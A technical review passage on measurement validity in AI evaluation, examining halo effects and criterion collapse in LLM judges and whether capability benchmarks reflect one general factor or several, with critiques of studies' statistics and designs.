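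Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, argues that the idea of a method effect depends on a realist view like Borsboom's, in which the thing being measured exists apart from the method. If "correctness" meant whatever a given judge's procedure produced, two judges who disagreed would be measuring two different things, and neither could be biased. The realist assumption is easy to accept for the accuracy of a date, but it is less clear for "helpfulness", which may cover several qualities that evaluators have chosen to add up rather than a single attribute.

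An evaluator who can deliberately change an attribute can test the causal claim directly. The edits described earlier do this, and Zhu's constructed answers come close. Because Zhu chose which elements each answer contained, the judge's leniency towards missing elements is evidence about what affects its verdicts, even without a second judge.

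## Testing whether an LLM judge keeps its criteria apart

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that LLM judges confuse their criteria, in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each system's answers to 500 difficult user questions with those of a fixed baseline model. Their four judges, all since superseded, were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In a single reply, the judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and then gave an overall verdict on the same scale.

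Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that criteria with different names behave almost like a single criterion.

### Two measures of a judge's marks

Their first measure, schematic adherence, asks how well the five marks predict the overall verdict. It is a regression,

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

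where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the mark on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that best fits all the comparisons. A second version adds the squares and products of the marks, in case the judge combines them in a less simple way. The score is the larger of the two $R^2$ values, the share of the verdicts' variance that the marks explain.

| Judge | Variance in the verdict left unexplained |
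|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges do not follow their rubric. But the prompt also tells the judge to decide, for each question, how much each criterion should count, while the regression allows only one set of weights for all questions. Suppose a judge bases its verdict only on correctness for half of the questions and only on style for the other half. If the two marks have equal variance and correlate at $\rho$, the regression explains $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance in the verdicts. With $\rho = 0$, it leaves 50% unexplained even though the judge follows the prompt exactly.

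With $\rho = 0.93$, the same judge would leave only 3.5%. The two main findings are therefore hard to reconcile for single comparisons. If the criteria were nearly interchangeable at that level, changing their weights would hardly matter, and even GPT-4o-mini's 26% would have to come from noise or from something outside the rubric. A simpler explanation is that the correlations of 0.93 describe systems' average scores over many questions, although the paper never says so outright. Unreadable replies, which count as ties, also add some noise, but DeepSeek-R1 without reasoning failed to give a usable mark only 13% to 17% of the time in the relevant runs, far too little to account for 90%.

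The second measure, psychometric validity, combines three statistics for each criterion:

1. Cronbach's alpha, with the questions as items, rescaled so that 0.70 counts as 0 and 0.95 as 1.
2. The cross-loading ratio, which is the criterion's loading on its own factor divided by its largest loading on any other, rescaled so that 1 counts as 0 and 2 as 1.
3. The average HTMT ratio with the other criteria, rescaled so that 0.85 counts as 0 and 0 as 1.

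The discriminant score is the harmonic mean of the rescaled cross-loading ratio and the rescaled HTMT. The index is the average of this score and the rescaled alpha, multiplied by the share of usable marks. For example, an alpha of 0.92, a cross-loading ratio of 1.5 and an HTMT of 0.60 rescale to 0.88, 0.50 and 0.29. The discriminant score is then 0.37, and the index is 0.63 if every mark is usable. If the judge left out a third of its marks, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did for safety, the index would fall to 0.42.

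Alpha has too much influence on this index. With 500 questions, an alpha of 0.90 requires an average correlation between questions of only about 0.018, so nearly any judge with some consistent preference among systems will reach it. A judge that gave the same mark on all five criteria could still score 0.5 out of 1. The HTMT ratios alone are more informative than the index.

Some of the overlap also comes from the rubric, which defines correctness to include following style and formatting instructions. It also includes guidance that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A judge that followed the rubric faithfully would therefore give correlated scores.

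### Better systems or a confused judge?

The high correlations could also come from real differences between the systems. In the comparison that gave 0.93, the systems ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Almost any judge would correctly rank OPT-125M near the bottom on correctness, completeness and style.

The earlier formula for averaging over answers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a fifth of the variance in each criterion's marks lies between systems, the systems' true levels on two criteria correlate at 0.95, and the remaining differences between answers correlate at only 0.2. Marks on the two criteria then correlate at 0.35 across single answers and at 0.94 across systems averaged over 500 questions. A correlation of 0.93 across systems could therefore come from a judge that separates its criteria fairly well or from one that doesn't separate them at all.

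Averaging probably explains another of the paper's results. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which summarise each system's wins and losses in one number, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. They take this as a sign that such ratings hide uncertainty in the judgments, but plain averages would have given much the same result. Also, if the regression has one row per system, as a ranking implies, it fits only about a dozen numbers. The version with squares and products has 20 terms, enough to fit any dozen numbers perfectly.

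### Halo in essay marking

In a preregistered audit, Sunkavalli used human raters as the standard for how strongly a judge's marks should correlate with one another. Twelve judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, three times each.

The analysis first tries to remove the effect of the essays' real quality. A many-facet Rasch model predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual mark minus the prediction. If a rater's residuals are mostly positive for one essay and mostly negative for another, the rater has an overall opinion of each essay that its estimated quality doesn't explain. The analysis measures halo as the average correlation between residuals for different competencies.

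For the judges, this correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. No individual human marks were available for the Brazilian essays, so the human baseline came from trained raters who had marked two sets of English-language essays on several traits. The raters' correlations were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges showed much more halo than the raters of the first set and about as much as the raters of the second. The judges' correlation exceeded the pooled human baseline by 0.116, just above the registered margin of 0.10.

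Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges score the English essays on the same traits the humans scored and, for each essay set, fitted a single model to the judges' and humans' scores together.

| Essays | Judges: range (median) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Using the same essays and traits removed one flaw of the original comparison. But the humans' halo figures also rose, from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, even though their marks had not changed.

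The number of raters in the model can explain this rise. In a simplified version, the model estimates an essay's quality by averaging all its marks. If there are four traits, and each rater's personal impression of an essay has the same variance as the random error in a single mark, the halo correlation should be 0.50. With only two raters, half of the variance of their impressions ends up in the estimate of quality, and the correlation between residuals is only 0.27. With thirteen raters, it is 0.47. The original comparison took the judges' figures from a panel of twelve and the humans' from panels of two, which made the humans' halo look small.

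The second comparison may be biased in the other direction. Eleven judges and two humans supplied the marks, so the judges largely determined the estimate of each essay's quality. The earlier evidence on correlated errors suggests that judges share some of their impressions, and any shared impression counts as quality and disappears from their residuals. In the simplified model, if judges share 80% of the variance of their impressions, the residual correlation is 0.16 for a judge and 0.59 for a human with the same amount of halo, which is fairly close to the pattern in the table.

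Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second check came only after the direction of the first result was known. A better test would use a separate panel of experts to estimate each essay's quality, so that neither group being compared could influence the estimate.

Comparisons among the judges are more reliable, because all of them marked the same Brazilian essays and their scores were analysed with the same statistical model. These comparisons show that a judge's agreement with humans is a poor guide to its halo. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated almost equally with the human totals, at 0.50 and 0.51, but their halo correlations were 0.49 and 0.15.

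### Editing one quality and watching the marks

An experiment can change one quality of a text and check which of a judge's scores change, which avoids having to estimate how good the text really is. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) started this line of work in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* after noticing that GPT-3.5's scores for one quality could agree better with experts' scores for a different quality than with their scores for the same one. They designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a single quality, and had GPT-4 apply them to 1,000 short texts. Forty human annotators checked a sample to establish which criteria each edit should affect. LLM judges then scored the original and edited texts on 11 criteria.

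The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell after four of the edits. Bold marks the criterion each edit was meant to lower.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| A fact that contradicts the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | **3.68** | 3.41 |
| Added details that the source does not support | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | **2.17** |
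| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.16 |

A contradiction lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points although the grammar was fine, so a flaw in one quality affected the score for another. Putting the sentences in the wrong order hardly changed any score, even the one for coherence. The added details came closest to the intended result, because they lowered one score a lot and the two least related to it only a little.

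GPT-4 detected more of the flaws relevant to the given criterion, but was also more influenced by irrelevant ones. Defining the criteria in more detail made little difference, and telling the judge to consider only the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Similar patterns appeared even when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judges applied a default standard of quality whatever the prompt asked for. The figures are too old to describe current judges, but the design is still good.

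*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, from August 2026, applied a stricter version of it to seven newer judges. In symbols, the two numbers mentioned earlier are

$$S = P(\text{same verdict after a harmless edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict after a meaningful edit}).$$

The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some meaningful edits widened the scope of the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it stronger without widening it, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The harmless edits changed formatting, register or word order. Three people labelled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited, and an edit counted only if the majority agreed it had the intended effect.

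A judge that changes its verdict after almost any edit will have a high $R$, so the researchers had to compare judges at similar values of $S$. They asked each judge for a grade, then set the cut-off between passing and failing so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. At these cut-offs, the judges on average kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1%, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, 9.3%.

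The judges detected 38.3% of the edits to scope and 26.2% of those to strength, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges detected more of the scope edits, though for one the gap was only 0.3 points. Detection was highest for a stronger quantifier and for an extension to a new domain (44.5% each), and lowest for a missing hedge (21.0%). However, the judges detected the removal of a stated condition, which counts as a change in strength, more often than two of the four kinds of change in scope, and a different grouping devised after the fact fits the results somewhat better. The gap therefore describes these particular edits well but is weaker evidence that judges treat scope and strength separately.

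The 94.5% figure probably makes the judges look better than they are. The annotators could not agree on whether padding and elaboration left a claim unchanged, so the researchers excluded both kinds of edit and did not test the judges' well-known sensitivity to length. The researchers also state in the abstract that asking a model for accuracy has opposite effects on scope and strength, but they did not run that experiment.

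Editing answers separates halo from real overlap between criteria, which correlation cannot do. If an evaluator changes one date and leaves the prose alone, a fall in the style mark can't be explained by correct answers tending to be well written. The result also doesn't depend on how widely the systems differ. However, each edit must affect quality on only one criterion, and adding a contradiction may also make a text less coherent. Editing also can't show how much the effect matters among ordinary answers, which differ in many ways at once. To show whether a flaw affects the marks for other criteria, a study has to have the judge mark every criterion after every edit, as in the 2024 experiment. A study with a single criterion, like the one on scientific claims, can't show this.

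### What agreement with public labels can hide

Evaluators might try to catch an insensitive judge by comparing its choices with the labels in public datasets. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well simple programs could predict those labels from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting and character patterns. For each pair of answers, the programs had to pick the one labeled as preferred, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

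| Dataset | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

A fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, rates each answer on its own, so it has no figure for pairs. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers to remove length as a clue, but this mostly reversed the clue, so choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, which came closest to chance, deliberately presents every pair at three levels of style.

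A program that ignores meaning could therefore match a judge that agrees with 65% of the MT-Bench votes. Much higher agreement would be better evidence for the judge, because these predictors could not reach it. The labels aren't necessarily wrong, since people may have good reasons to prefer a tidy answer. But if both the judge and the human voters respond to formatting, their agreement will look like convergent validity for whatever quality the dataset is supposed to measure.

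### Scoring criteria together or one at a time

If a judge bases all five marks on one overall impression, asking for each mark separately might help. Feuer and colleagues tried this for correctness, conciseness and style. The absolute scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the systems stayed largely the same, and they concluded that joint scoring had not caused the criteria to collapse. This is weak evidence, because systems as far apart in quality as OPT-125M and GPT-4 would keep their order under almost any procedure. A more relevant test would compare the correlations among the criteria under joint and separate scoring, but Feuer and colleagues report scores and rankings instead.

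Sunkavalli measured the correlations after six of the cheaper judges marked 125 essays again, with a separate request for each of the five competencies. The median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory and small, but comparing the same judges on the same essays avoids most of the problems of comparing judges with humans.

The largest comparison of marking criteria separately and marking them together found little difference in accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mark about 5,000 combinations of answer and criterion from nine human-labeled sets. Each judge marked them twice, once with a separate request for every criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request. Agreement with the human labels differed significantly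 in only four of the 27 comparisons.

Two of the four favoured joint scoring, by about 6 percentage points for both Luna and Gemini on essays by language learners. The other two favoured separate scoring, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. Only the two gains on the essays remained significant after the main correction for the number of comparisons. They may have arisen partly because both judges marked the essays too harshly and joint scoring made them a little more lenient. With joint scoring, Luna's accuracy on the essays' cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%, while its accuracy on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology rose.

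Switching procedures changed 24% of Luna's individual marks, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Repeating an identical joint request on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12%, respectively, so run-to-run noise explains only part of the change. The two runs were eight days apart and used model names without fixed versions, so a model update might also have contributed.

Halo can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the judge makes one error that affects all five marks in a joint reply, but five independent errors of the same size in separate replies. Each mark is as accurate as before, but the marks correlate less. The average of the five also becomes more accurate, because independent errors partly cancel. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with human labels, not correlations between criteria, so their results are not evidence for or against the fall in halo.

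This explanation also suggests that separate requests can remove a misreading that happens once in one reply, but not the bias of a judge that always gives credit for polish. An evaluator can check for this bias by editing only the polish of an answer and seeing whether the scores on the other criteria change when each is scored separately.

In the rubric study, separate scoring required 4.9 times as many requests as joint scoring but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, largely because judges generate output for every criterion under either procedure. Separate scoring is probably worth the extra money when someone will act on the differences between criteria, for instance by using the safety score as a separate check. Joint scoring will often be enough for a single overall ranking of systems.

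### When a dimension does separate

Low correlations need as much scrutiny as high ones. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored seven models on four benchmarks for correctness, consistency, robustness, local coherence, efficiency and stability. Across the 28 model-benchmark pairs, correctness and consistency correlated at 0.928. Local coherence, which measures whether consecutive sentences in a model's reasoning avoid contradicting each other, correlated with correctness at −0.083 and had no significant correlation with any other dimension. Phi-2, the least accurate model, had the highest coherence score.

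As with the nine metrics in *Coordinates of Capability*, this apparently strong discriminant validity may come from the traits or from the methods. The study measured coherence with a different method from the one it used for most of the other traits. Correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency all depend on the same final answer extracted from each response. Some of their overlap is built into the formulas, because efficiency is zero for any wrong answer and the robustness score covers only questions the model initially got right. Coherence comes from a separate classifier that looks for contradictions between neighbouring sentences and ignores the final answer.

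The classifier might also be measuring something other than coherence. A one-sentence response automatically receives a perfect score, which could favour models that explain little. Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores from this type of classifier correlated with human judgments at no more than 0.453. With only 28 observations, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.083 runs from about −0.44 to 0.30, and it would be wider if the calculation accounted for the same seven models appearing four times each. Human ratings of coherence for the same responses would be the most useful addition. If they agreed with the classifier and were unrelated to correctness, the separation would be much more convincing.

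## Testing capability benchmarks for a general factor

Many capability benchmarks need no judge because a program can check the answers against a key, yet their scores still rise and fall together. Across the 17 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Dividing 0.68 by 0.79 gives a rough equivalent of the HTMT ratio, 0.86, which is just above the usual limit of 0.85.

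Correlations between benchmark scores here could come from real links between abilities, from differences in the models' size and age, or from both, but not from one judge's halo effect. Most attempts to separate the first two explanations use factor analysis, with models as rows and benchmarks as columns.

### Three factors, then one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance, but the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.70. Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, provided better evidence for separate abilities because it correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor.

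However, the tasks differed in method as well as trait. Three of the four tasks that defined the language-modelling factor measured how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text, while most of the other tasks required answering questions. A model tuned to answer questions may get worse at predicting the next word without losing any knowledge of language.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reported a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. In a bifactor model, the general factor explained 66% of the variance and omega hierarchical was 0.94.

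Besides the general factor, the researchers had expected four narrower abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That model produced negative variances, so they kept one with a single narrower factor that combined reading and subject knowledge. It fitted acceptably only after they allowed three pairs of tests to share variance that the factors didn't explain.

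Their table of correlations shows part of the reason. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, was grouped with two sets of mathematics problems as a supposed measure of fluid reasoning. It correlated with those at only 0.45 and 0.58, but at 0.79 to 0.95 with all six tests of reading and subject knowledge. The highest correlation was with Winogrande, a reading test in which the model also picks the better way to complete a text. Noise doesn't explain the low figures, because even the less reliable set of mathematics problems, with a reliability of 0.74, could have correlated with HellaSwag at up to about 0.86. HellaSwag therefore fails to converge with the mathematics tests, and its link with Winogrande may come from shared content or from the shared format.

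### Taking out model size

Models' scores on this general factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters. Kearns tested whether such factors merely reflect model size, using 4,395 open models and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

The first step was to predict each model's score on each set from its size alone, with a logistic scaling law:

$$\text{score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\log n-\beta)}}.$$

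Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is the score from guessing, $\beta$ is the size at which scores start to rise markedly, and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the rise. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the puzzle set. Kearns then correlated the residuals, and the average correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

A drop of that size is about what the standard formula for a partial correlation predicts. If size explains 30% of the variance in each of two scores that correlate at 0.64, then among models of equal size they correlate at

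$$\frac{0.64-0.30}{1-0.30}\approx 0.49.$$

So size accounts for some of the overlap, but models of the same size still tend to do consistently well or badly across benchmarks. Some of the remaining 0.48 may also be due to scale, since parameter count doesn't measure how much data a model was trained on.

The second step was what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model. An ordinary factor model explains the scores $x$ by factors $f$, loadings $L$ and errors $e$, and leaves the factors themselves unexplained. The structured version adds an equation for the factors:

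$$x = Lf + e, \qquad f = w\log n + u.$$

The weights $w$ measure how much each capability grows with size, and $u$ is the part of a model's capability that its size doesn't predict. Kearns also transformed the scores so that a straight line in the statistical model corresponds to a logistic curve in the data. The table shows the effect of each change.

| Model | Shares of the largest factors | RMSEA |
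|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| With transformed scores | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| With transformed scores and size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is illusory. The middle row doesn't support this, because the transformation had already split the dominant factor before size was added. Adding size left the shares almost unchanged. The general tendency also remained after the first step. The largest eigenvalue fell only from 11.70 to 9.34, which is still about half the variance of the 19 scores.

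The evidence on fit is mixed too. Size helps to predict nearly every score, so adding it unsurprisingly improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh a model's likelihood against its number of parameters. But adding size also raised the misfit statistic $\chi^2$ from 1,547 to 2,127. The structured model lets size affect the puzzles only through the five capability factors, so five weights have to reproduce 19 correlations with size, and they evidently don't reproduce them very well. Size must help with some puzzles in ways that the five factors don't capture.

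To test prediction, Kearns left out one set of puzzles at a time, estimated its relationship to the capabilities using the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 with the structured model, 1.473 with principal components and 3.561 with model size alone. The gap between the first two was not significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles on sequences of events in time. A paired test on the published errors, which suits the design better, gives a p-value of roughly 0.18. Both methods predicted clearly better than size alone, so the scores depend on more than model size.

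Even if controlling for model size had eliminated the general factor, the result would have needed careful interpretation. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 12, reading and arithmetic scores correlate largely because older pupils are better at both. Controlling for age shows whether pupils who read well for their age are also good at arithmetic for their age, but older pupils are still better readers. Model size is likewise a cause of capability, not a measurement error. Evaluators should control for size when studying what distinguishes models of similar size, but not when measuring how capable models are.

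### Release date and the economic benchmarks

Developers of the strongest models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted for release date instead. The data came from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, as of July 6, 2026. Four of its 12 benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work: professional tasks (GDPval), work in a computer terminal, banking procedures, and customer service with software tools. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all 12.

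Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data. The main structural question was whether the economic benchmarks would form their own factor, and they did not. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 against 1.79 for random data. The second eigenvalue, 0.91, fell below the random-data value of 1.57. Adjusting every benchmark for release date still left only one factor.

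Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5%, and its scores correlated with release date ($R^2 = 0.505$). Adjusting for date reduced its share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its size is very uncertain.

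The first factor's 74.5% share of the common variance is probably too low. The three factors' squared loadings sum to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, but the second eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix is only 0.91, which is the most that a second independent dimension can account for. The estimation method seems to have split some of the general variance between two factors. A first factor chosen to maximize its share of the common variance would account for at least about 83% of it. This would also explain why the first factor's share rose to 90.2% when only one configuration per model was kept, even though that only reduced the rows from 96 to 89. Because the share is so unstable, it is a poor basis for judging how much of a general factor is due to the passage of time.

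With three factors, the economic benchmarks did load on one factor, at 0.50 to 1.01. But so did a test of hard terminal tasks (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69), neither of which Zhu had classed as economic. Zhu treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new data, which seems right.

### Failing one test and passing the other

The second question was whether several factors predict a benchmark better than one overall score does. Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. To prevent information leakage, Zhu re-estimated the factors in each round without the models whose scores were being predicted.

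Ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients, explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores when it used the average and 80.8% when it used the factors. Using the factors reduced squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, and by 0.038 when each model had only one configuration. Predictions improved for three of the four economic benchmarks individually, and the interval for the fourth, customer service with tools, included zero.

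An invented example shows how a group of benchmarks can fail to form a factor and still be easier to predict with more than one number. In this example, general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each of 12 benchmarks. Four of them are economic benchmarks, which share a skill that accounts for another 10% of their variance. The remaining variance in every benchmark is noise or unique to that benchmark. The second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is about 0.40, far below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57 for 96 models, so parallel analysis would not detect the shared skill. Yet predicting an economic benchmark from the average of the other 11 leaves an error of 0.17, while weighting those 11 optimally leaves 0.13. The gain of 0.04 comes from the shared skill and is about what Zhu found.

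Parallel analysis is especially strict about a second factor when the first is this large. The random data it uses for comparison have no dominant factor, so nearly all the variance is available to their second eigenvalue. In the real data, the first eigenvalue accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, and the second would have needed 64% of the remainder to pass. The finding of "no separate economic factor" therefore means that any such factor is small, but it doesn't show that the economic benchmarks measure exactly what the others do.

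The predictive result doesn't show that the economic benchmarks measure something economic, either. Using several factors also improved prediction of the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, a larger gain than for the economic ones. The other economic benchmarks also stayed among the predictors, as did the hard terminal tasks, which are closely related to one of the targets. Zhu notes that hiding the whole economic group at once would be a sharper test.

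The comparison may also slightly favor the three factors. A plain average gives every benchmark the same weight, while a regression on three factors can give less weight to a noisy benchmark, which could help even if there were only one ability. A fair comparison would use the score from a one-factor model with estimated weights. Zhu also included the first of the three factors alone, but it explained just 11% of the economic variance. A real general factor could hardly do so much worse than a plain average, so this is another sign that the general variance was spread over several factors.

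The same spreading probably explains why the result reversed for random forests and gradient boosting, whose squared errors rose by 0.23 and 0.18 when they used three factors instead of the average. Both methods build decision trees, which split the models on one input at a time. A linear method can add the factors to recover general ability, but a tree needs many splits to approximate the sum, and 96 models are too few to support many. The trees also did worse than ridge regression when given the average. Their reversal is weak evidence against several dimensions, but it shows that the advantage of using three factors depends on the prediction method.

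Other studies have also found that several numbers predict performance better than one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* collected the public scores of 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, with only 23.3% of the cells filled. It hid some of the known scores and recovered them most accurately with two factors. Arda and Zheng (2026), in *SkillEval*, worked with single questions instead of whole benchmarks, using 3,811 models and 9,523 questions. They had language models identify the skills that each question requires, and found that a model's skill profile predicted its answers to new questions better than its average score did. A single index seems to lose a little useful information, which is a good reason to publish separate scores but does little to show that each score measures the skill it is named after.

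### How the retention rule decides the answer

Much of the disagreement about the number of factors comes from the rules used to count them. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Their scores came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so their result is not independent of Zhu's.

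| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method (balances fit and simplicity) | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Recovery of hidden scores | 2 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
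| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

The studies also differ in their models and tests, so the table alone doesn't prove that the choice of rule affects how many factors are kept. Zhu's data do, because Zhu applied several rules to the same scores. Parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule kept one factor, the Bayesian information criterion preferred four, and prediction was still improving slightly at five, the largest number Zhu tried.

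Maimon and colleagues assumed that their eight factors are uncorrelated, so their solution is not evidence against a general factor. The assumption rules out the most obvious alternative, several related skills under one general ability, and forces any general ability to be split across several factors. Requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance also raises their number when the tests are noisy, since some of that variance is noise. Maimon and colleagues say themselves that eight is not the uniquely correct number, though the eight skills may still be a useful summary for choosing a model.

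Parallel analysis also retains smaller factors when there are more rows, so sample size explains part of the difference between Kearns's five factors and Zhu's one.

### Relatives and saturated tests

Treating the number of models as the sample size assumes that the models are independent, but many are related. Of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed, nine were versions of GPT-3 or its instruction-tuned successor and eight came from the company Cohere. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models with only 64 architectures. Random data with 19 columns typically have a first eigenvalue of about 1.1 with 4,395 independent rows, but about 2.2 with 64 rows. The right threshold lies somewhere in between, since models with the same architecture do differ, and a higher threshold would probably have left fewer than five factors. Related models can also create a factor. If one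 developer trains all its models heavily on mathematics, scores on the mathematics benchmarks will correlate in a way that reflects that developer's choices.

Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to reduce the number of closely related models. Their last step dropped models that had the same number of parameters and similar names. This removes renumbered versions of a model, but not descendants of the same base model that have unrelated names. The main results hardly changed in samples of 1,599 and 2,415, which is reassuring about close copies but less so about more distantly related models. A stronger check would repeat the analysis leaving out one model family at a time.

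Saturated benchmarks can produce spurious factors. In a simple example, models are spread evenly over an ability scale from 0 to 100. Scores on easy tests rise linearly with ability up to 50 and then stay at full marks, while scores on hard tests stay at zero up to 50 and then rise linearly. All the tests measure the same ability without error, yet an easy test and a hard one correlate at only 0.60, while two of the same kind correlate perfectly. Five tests of each kind give eigenvalues of 8 and 2, so any of the usual rules would report a second factor, though it reflects only the difficulty of the tests.

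Differences in difficulty may lie behind several published factors. Maimon and colleagues observe that a test of news paraphrases and a test of legal contracts share a factor, and suggest that both are simple and attract high scores. Kearns's three main capabilities begin to rise at successively larger model sizes, and the last appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns interprets them as three kinds of skill, from simple counting to tracking several steps at once, but they could also be three levels of difficulty. In Zhu's data, scores on a set of frontier physics problems were bunched near zero, and a transformation that stretches out the ends of the scale raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. Plotting each pair of benchmarks before factoring them is useful because a correlation understates how closely two benchmarks are related when the relationship is curved.

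### One method for each trait

Most of these studies could not serve as multitrait-multimethod tests even with better statistics, because their benchmarks don't cross subjects with formats. Zhu's economic benchmarks mostly require many steps and tool use, whereas the academic ones score single answers. If the economic benchmarks had formed a factor, it could have reflected skill at paid work or just skill at using tools. The general factor is similarly ambiguous because it could partly reflect skill at doing benchmarks, whatever their subject.

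The scoring method can also be confounded with the trait. Maimon and colleagues scored their 25 classification tasks with standard metrics and used one judge, DeepSeek-R1, to score all 19 tasks that required written answers. They named one of their factors "instruction following and generation", and it may partly reflect that judge's scoring biases. Those biases can't fully explain their results, because other written tasks loaded on different factors. Rescoring the written answers with human raters or a different kind of metric would show how much of the factor remains.

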